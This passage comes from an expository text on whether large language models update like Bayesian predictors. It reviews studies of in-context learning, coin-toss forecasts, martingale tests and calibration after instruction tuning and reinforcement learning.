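For a yes-or-no outcome, conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of an interval. After five heads from a coin with a bias of either 0.2 or 0.8, the exact predictor gives heads a probability of 0.799, so even its set would have to include both heads and tails to be right 90% of the time in that context. That set has the required coverage, but it doesn't include the probability of heads, which someone deciding whether to bet on heads would need.

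Exchangeability fails when the population changes. If the standard deviation of the errors rises from 1 to 1.5 after we set a 90% interval, the interval's coverage falls to 73%. New labelled cases from the changed population can restore the guarantee, as they can for recalibration.

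## Large language models as Bayesian learners

Pretraining a large language model also minimizes log loss, here on the next token of a text, so the log-loss identity still applies. The ideal forecast is the distribution of the next token given all the earlier ones. In the experiments described so far, a program defined the ideal forecast, but a language model's training text was written by people. Nobody specified a prior over coins for that text or knows how often it contains fair coins, trick coins or sequences that someone made up.

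The documents also range from biographies to computer code, and many contain copied passages, so they aren't independent draws from one family of tasks. After pretraining, developers usually train the model further to follow instructions and earn rewards, for example for answers that people prefer or a program can check. The ideal output is then no longer the conditional distribution of text.

Anyone who compares a language model's coin-toss forecasts with exact Bayesian prediction has to choose a prior. If the model's forecast differs from the exact answer under that prior, the model may be updating badly, or it may be updating correctly from a different prior.

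### Inferring a hidden concept

In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) trace in-context learning to the coherence of the documents in ordinary training text. A short biography, for example, typically gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To continue it well, a model has to infer what kind of document it is, which they call the document's concept. A prompt might list Albert Einstein as German and Mahatma Gandhi as Indian and then name Marie Curie. If the model infers the biography concept from the examples, it predicts "Polish". In their account, the model's prediction is the posterior predictive distribution (PPD), with the concept as the latent task.

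This inference is difficult because prompts don't look like training documents. A biography usually gives a person's occupation after their nationality, but the prompt gives another person's name. Xie and colleagues prove that the inference can still succeed if the training documents come from hidden Markov models, one for each concept, and the language model has learned their distribution exactly. They also assume that the prompt's concept occurs in training, that the separator between examples reveals little about the concept, and that the start of each example resembles the text that usually follows a separator. Their remaining assumptions mainly ensure that the prompt has a nonzero probability under its own concept.

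Each example must then provide more evidence for the right concept than the unnatural joins can remove. Suppose an example favours the right concept over a rival by 5 bits on average and the joins remove at most 3. Each example then adds at least 2 bits on average, so five examples add at least 10 bits, which corresponds to odds of at least 1,024 to 1. Longer examples help because their inputs also carry evidence. With enough examples, the model's most probable output is the best possible answer.

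This guarantee covers only which output ranks first. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.51 when the correct probability is 0.95 would still satisfy it, so the theorem explains accuracy from a few examples better than it justifies trusting the model's probabilities.

Xie and colleagues tested the idea on 1,000 synthetic documents generated from five concepts. In-context learning failed when the training data covered only one concept or when the prompts came from concepts missing from the training data. Transformers with 12 and 16 layers had the same validation loss but answered 81% and 85% of prompts correctly in one setting. A recurrent network with a slightly higher loss reached 96%. Prompts are rare under the training distribution, so errors on them have little effect on the average loss.

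Reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. Some of this change could also occur with exact prediction, because the order of tokens carries information in a hidden Markov model.

### The martingale tests of 2024

Falck and colleagues checked the martingale property, that a forecast stays the same on average when the model adds outcomes it sampled itself, on three kinds of synthetic data:

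- coin tosses with a bias of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7
- normally distributed numbers with mean −1, 0 or 1 and variance 1
- descriptions of patients, in which 70% of those with a symptom and 30% of those without it have a disease

The researchers tested Llama 2 and Mistral models with 7 billion parameters, two sizes of GPT-3, and GPT-3.5, and used GPT-4 in only some of the experiments. Each prompt stated that the observations were independent draws from the same distribution. For the coin tosses and numbers, each model then produced 200 rollouts per setting. In one of two checks, the researchers compared the average of the first half of each rollout with that of the second half. They compared the results with 95% intervals from an exact Bayesian predictor. With 50 observed tosses, the choice of prior hardly affected these intervals.

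After seeing 50 tosses, the models generated 25 more that were mostly consistent with the martingale property, with GPT-4 the main exception. When they generated 100 more, the results drifted more often. Every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test on normally distributed numbers, and GPT-3.5 departed from the exact predictor in other settings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed the test on patient data.

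Falck and colleagues also measured how the spread of the rollouts shrank as the models saw more tosses of a fair coin. The spread should halve when the number of tosses quadruples. For Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 it shrank too slowly, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had seen few tosses. Mistral and the largest GPT-3 model came closer to the right rate. They conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

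That conclusion is sound for exact Bayesian prediction of independent data, but approximation errors accumulate in rollouts. If each sampled outcome had a 1% chance of error, 22% of 25-step rollouts and 63% of 100-step rollouts would contain at least one. Falck and colleagues anticipated this objection, so they kept the rollouts fairly short and removed outliers. They also acknowledge that their small synthetic tasks differ from common uses of language models. The models they tested are now several generations old.

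Another objection is that an exact Bayesian predictor could fail the test because of its prior. In real text, a sequence described as random may contain a trend or have been made up by a person, and the prior could allow for this. Whatever its cause, the drift is still a problem for someone who uses a model to simulate the missing half of a drug trial.

### Heads-biased priors and short memories

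Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, tried to separate a model's prior from how it updates on evidence. They gave open models 50 differently worded prompts about a coin flip and measured the probabilities the models assigned to "heads" and "tails" as the next word. Every model favoured heads. When a prompt stated how often the coin landed heads, models without instruction tuning still gave heads a probability of about 60% to 80%, mostly regardless of the stated frequency. Instruction-tuned models did somewhat better, mainly for coins that always or never landed heads.

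Gupta and colleagues found that showing language models actual coin flips improved their forecasts more than describing the coin's bias did. Llama-3.1-8B's forecasts improved considerably after three flips, but even after 100 the forecasts didn't fully match the coin's bias. Gupta and colleagues attribute most of the remaining error to the models' poor priors.

A poor prior should matter less as tosses accumulate. Suppose a model behaves as if its prior were Beta(7, 3), which favours heads. After 5 heads in 32 tosses, it gives the next toss a 0.286 probability of heads, compared with 0.176 under the uniform prior. After 50 heads in 320 tosses, the probabilities are 0.173 and 0.158.

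The models' updating also differed from the exact rule for a fixed coin. Gupta and colleagues used sequences of 100 flips in which the probability of heads changed from 0.75 to 0.25 halfway through. They fitted a rule that multiplies both counts in the Beta distribution by a number γ before adding each new flip. This is the exact rule for a fixed coin when γ = 1. If γ is smaller, older flips count for less, and the total weight of all past flips never exceeds 1/(1 − γ). The table gives γ, with this limit in brackets, for the three models they fitted both with and without instruction tuning.

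| Model | Without instruction tuning | With instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.49 (2.0 flips) | 0.31 (1.4 flips) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 (8.4 flips) | 0.47 (1.9 flips) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.69 (3.2 flips) | 0.91 (11.2 flips) |

Gupta and colleagues describe this as local Bayesian updating with a slight discount, but the discount is more than slight for most of these values. Even with γ = 0.88, the forecast for a fair coin would keep fluctuating with a standard deviation of 0.13, however long the sequence. However, the bias did change in these sequences, which makes it sensible to give old flips less weight. The fitted values can't show whether the discount comes from a poor memory or from a prior in which a coin's bias can change.

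### The cost in bits

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, measured the gap from exact Bayesian prediction in bits. They gave Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters random sequences of 256 symbols, drawn from a set of two or four, and compared the models' forecasts with the exact answer. For two symbols, the prior was Beta(½, ½), which gives a symbol seen h times in n draws a probability of (h + ½)/(n + 1) of coming next. They mixed each forecast with 1% of a uniform one to avoid probabilities near zero.

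They also averaged the forecasts over different orderings of the same symbols. This removes part of the error, as averaging over an ensemble does, but needs only one network.

| Task | Parameters | Gap with one order (bits) | Gap after averaging over orders (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two symbols | 7 billion | 0.020 | 0.0022 |
| Two symbols | 14 billion | 0.011 | 0.0010 |
| Four symbols | 7 billion | 0.039 | 0.0049 |
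| Four symbols | 14 billion | 0.022 | 0.0046 |

The last column reverses the arguments of the KL divergence, which makes little difference for gaps this small. Most of the error therefore seems to come from the arbitrary order of the symbols.

The larger model's gap of 0.011 bits is small in absolute terms, but it is about four times the loss of roughly 0.003 bits that the exact predictor still incurs after 256 tosses because the bias is uncertain. Feder and Urbanke's two-layer coin network, trained only for this task, had an average gap roughly a thousand times smaller than the larger model's.

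Harder problems produced larger gaps. When the 7-billion-parameter model continued a list of inputs and outputs from a noisy linear relationship, the gap for the next digit was 0.388 bits after 25 examples and 0.131 bits after 100. With two inputs per example, the corresponding gaps were 0.669 and 0.318 bits.

The models' forecasts were closer to the Bayesian prediction under this prior than to the raw symbol frequencies, especially in short contexts, where raw frequencies give unseen symbols a probability of zero. They were not consistently closer to that prediction than to the add-one rule's, which is exact under a uniform prior. The data therefore support the view that the models average over uncertainty, but they don't show which prior the models have.

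Chlon and colleagues also checked whether the 7-billion-parameter model uses counts. A linear probe recovered the sequence's length and number of ones almost perfectly from the activations. Replacing a small part of the activations with those from a prompt with different counts moved the forecast 85% to 88% of the way to that prompt's forecast, while random replacements had no such effect.

Making a forecast less sensitive to the order of the examples in the prompt doesn't necessarily make it better. When Chlon and colleagues gave the examples the same position numbers, the variation between orders fell by a factor of 21, but log loss worsened from 0.616 to 0.636 nats. Averaging over orders avoids this trade-off, but the benefit can be small. On 1,200 questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, averaging over 16 orders of the worked examples raised accuracy only from 69.9% to 70.1%.

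Chlon and colleagues accept Falck and colleagues' finding that language models are not exact Bayesian predictors. They object that a failed consistency test doesn't measure how much accuracy the model loses. The two sets of results are compatible. A model can forecast the next toss well and still drift over 100 simulated tosses, because every small error enters the context for the next forecast.

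### Updating over a conversation

People often give a model evidence over several messages. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven instruction-tuned models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. In one task, the models saw 100 flips of a coin, one per message, and predicted the next flip. Their forecasts usually moved in the right direction, but smaller models often stayed too close to 0.5, and larger models often went too far towards 0 or 1.

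Gupta and colleagues' explanation, a poor prior, doesn't easily account for that overshooting. After 100 flips, a prior that gave reasonable weight to every bias would have little influence on the forecast. A prior that allowed only nearly one-sided coins could produce such forecasts, but then the prior would be the main fault, even if the model updated correctly.

Dividing the same 100 flips into messages differently also changed the models' forecasts, though the exact forecast stayed the same. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the mean absolute difference from the exact forecast was 0.264 with one flip per message, 0.153 with ten per message, and 0.182 with all 100 in one message. Larger models were less sensitive to how the flips were divided.

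In another task, the prompt described four types of user by their average ratings of 50 items. The model then saw a new user's ratings one at a time and had to infer the user's hidden type and use it to predict their rating of another item. The table shows the average total variation distance from the exact answer, where 0 is a perfect match and 100 is the maximum.

| Model | User's type | Next rating |
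|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion | 61 | 28 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 62 | 40 |
| Llama, 70 billion | 45 | 53 |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 61 | 37 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 56 | 50 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 51 | 57 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 47 | 66 |

The largest models were best at identifying the type, but their rating forecasts were among the furthest from the exact ones. Some gap is unavoidable, because the exact predictor used each type's full distribution of ratings and the prompt gave only averages, but that doesn't explain why the gap grew with model size. It may have grown because larger models put too much probability on a single rating, as they did on one side of the coin. Some models predicted ratings better when told which type they had inferred, so they had not been making full use of that inference.

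Samanta and colleagues found a similar pattern in medical triage, where no exact answer was available. Even when simulated patients described their symptoms accurately, the models classified 54% to 95% of urgent cases as emergencies.

If the right prior is unknown, we can check a model's updates against its own earlier estimates. *BASIL* (2025) asks a model for probabilities before and after it sees some evidence, and uses Bayes' rule to calculate what the second should be. For example, if a model gives a claim a probability of 0.3, and assigns the evidence a probability of 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false, its new probability for the claim should be 0.24/0.38 ≈ 0.63. This holds even if 0.3 was a poor starting point. The comparison can help distinguish a reasonable response to evidence from sycophancy, where a model changes its answer to agree with the user. Like the martingale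 test, it measures consistency, not accuracy.

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu et al., 2026) further trains language models to imitate an assistant that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. According to Samanta and colleagues, this improves interactive recommendations, but the evaluation mainly measures whether the model's choices agree with the assistant's. That is a weaker test than comparing probabilities. If the exact probability that a user prefers one of two options is 0.6, a model that gives 0.95 still recommends the same option.

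### Token probabilities, samples and written percentages

A user who wants a language model's probability of heads can read the probability of the token "heads", ask the question many times and count the answers, or ask for a percentage. The three methods can give different numbers for the same model and coin.

The token probability is the network's direct output. Suppose that after 5 heads in 32 tosses, a model gives "heads" a probability of 0.15 and "tails" 0.60. The other 0.25 goes to words that could begin a longer answer, such as "The" or "It". Rescaling the two outcomes to sum to 1 gives heads 0.15/0.75 = 0.20. The result can depend on the wording of the question and the labels for the outcomes. Samanta and colleagues labelled the outcomes A and B, then asked each question again with the letters swapped, because models can give one letter a higher probability whatever it stands for.

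The frequency of heads over repeated samples matches the rescaled token probability only if the model answers immediately and the software samples at a temperature of 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. At a temperature of 0.7, a probability of 0.20 becomes 0.12, and at 0 the model always answers tails. If the model reasons before answering, it may conclude that tails is more likely and give that answer every time. The frequency then measures how consistently the model chooses an answer rather than the probability of heads. Sampling also adds noise, with a standard error of 4 percentage points for 100 samples at a probability of 0.20.

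A written percentage is a series of tokens with its own probability. A model might calculate 6/34 in its reasoning and write "18%", even though its token probability for heads is 0.20. It might also give the text "18%" a probability of 0.9, which is the probability of writing that figure, not of the coin landing heads. Pretraining on toss outcomes pushes the token probability for heads towards the posterior predictive distribution, but it doesn't require a written percentage to match it. Pretraining on text that contains percentages rewards predicting what people write, whether or not their estimates are calibrated.

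For a coin with a stated prior, the written figure could be the best of the three, because the model can apply the formula. There is no formula for a question such as whether a company will miss a deadline, and the only way to tell whether written percentages are reliable is to compare them with outcomes.

Gupta et al., Chlon et al. and Samanta et al. read token probabilities, while Falck et al. sampled continuations, so their results don't directly show how accurate a percentage stated in a chatbot's reply is. Samanta et al. also cite a 2026 paper by Pal et al., which found that models can update their beliefs coherently and still act in ways that don't match those beliefs.

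### Calibration after further training

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 found that the pretrained model was well calibrated and that later training made its calibration significantly worse, as Samanta and colleagues recount. A change of this kind is to be expected when training rewards correct answers. Reinforcement learning commonly maximizes the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the model as it was before this stage. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, derives the output distribution that achieves the maximum,

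π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) exp(r(y, x)/β),

where π_ref is the earlier model and r(y, x) is the reward for answer y to question x.

Suppose the earlier model gives heads a probability of exactly 0.176, and training gives a reward of 1 for predicting the toss correctly and 0 otherwise. The average reward is 0.176 for answering heads and 0.824 for answering tails. With β = 0.5, the best distribution puts the probability of heads at about 0.055. The new model gets a higher average reward, but its token probability is no longer a calibrated forecast. In this example, recalibration could undo the change, because a higher original probability always leads to a higher new one.

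If the reward were instead the negative log loss of a written percentage, a model that wrote 18% would receive close to the highest possible average reward. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't have to harm every kind of probability. Fan also notes that practical training methods only approximate the formula's optimum.

Samanta and colleagues cite two other explanations for overconfidence. Leng and colleagues (2025) found that the reward models that score answers automatically during training tend to give confident answers higher scores, regardless of quality. Kalai and colleagues (2025) argue that common benchmarks encourage guessing. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns zero, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average. If a wrong answer lost one point instead, the same guess would average −0.8 points, and "I don't know"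 would score higher.

The effects of instruction tuning were less uniform in the coin experiments. Tuning helped models account for a stated bias, but it shortened the fitted memory of two models and lengthened that of the third. In tests by Falck and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were less consistent on coin tosses than the largest GPT-3, which had no instruction tuning. These models also differ in other ways, so comparing the same model before and after tuning gives better evidence.

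In one test by Chlon and colleagues, averaging over the order of examples barely improved calibration. On multiple-choice questions made from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, averaging over eight orders reduced the expected calibration error from 0.320 to 0.310, with accuracy at about 43%. Most of the error must therefore have come from something other than the order of examples.

The newest models in these tests of Bayesian updating are from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, and the newest closed model is GPT-4. None of the tests covers Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. Gupta and colleagues left out closed models because their method needs token probabilities that aren't available for those models. They note that the probabilities could instead be estimated by repeated sampling, but that this is costly and a provider's caching or temperature settings could distort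 the results.
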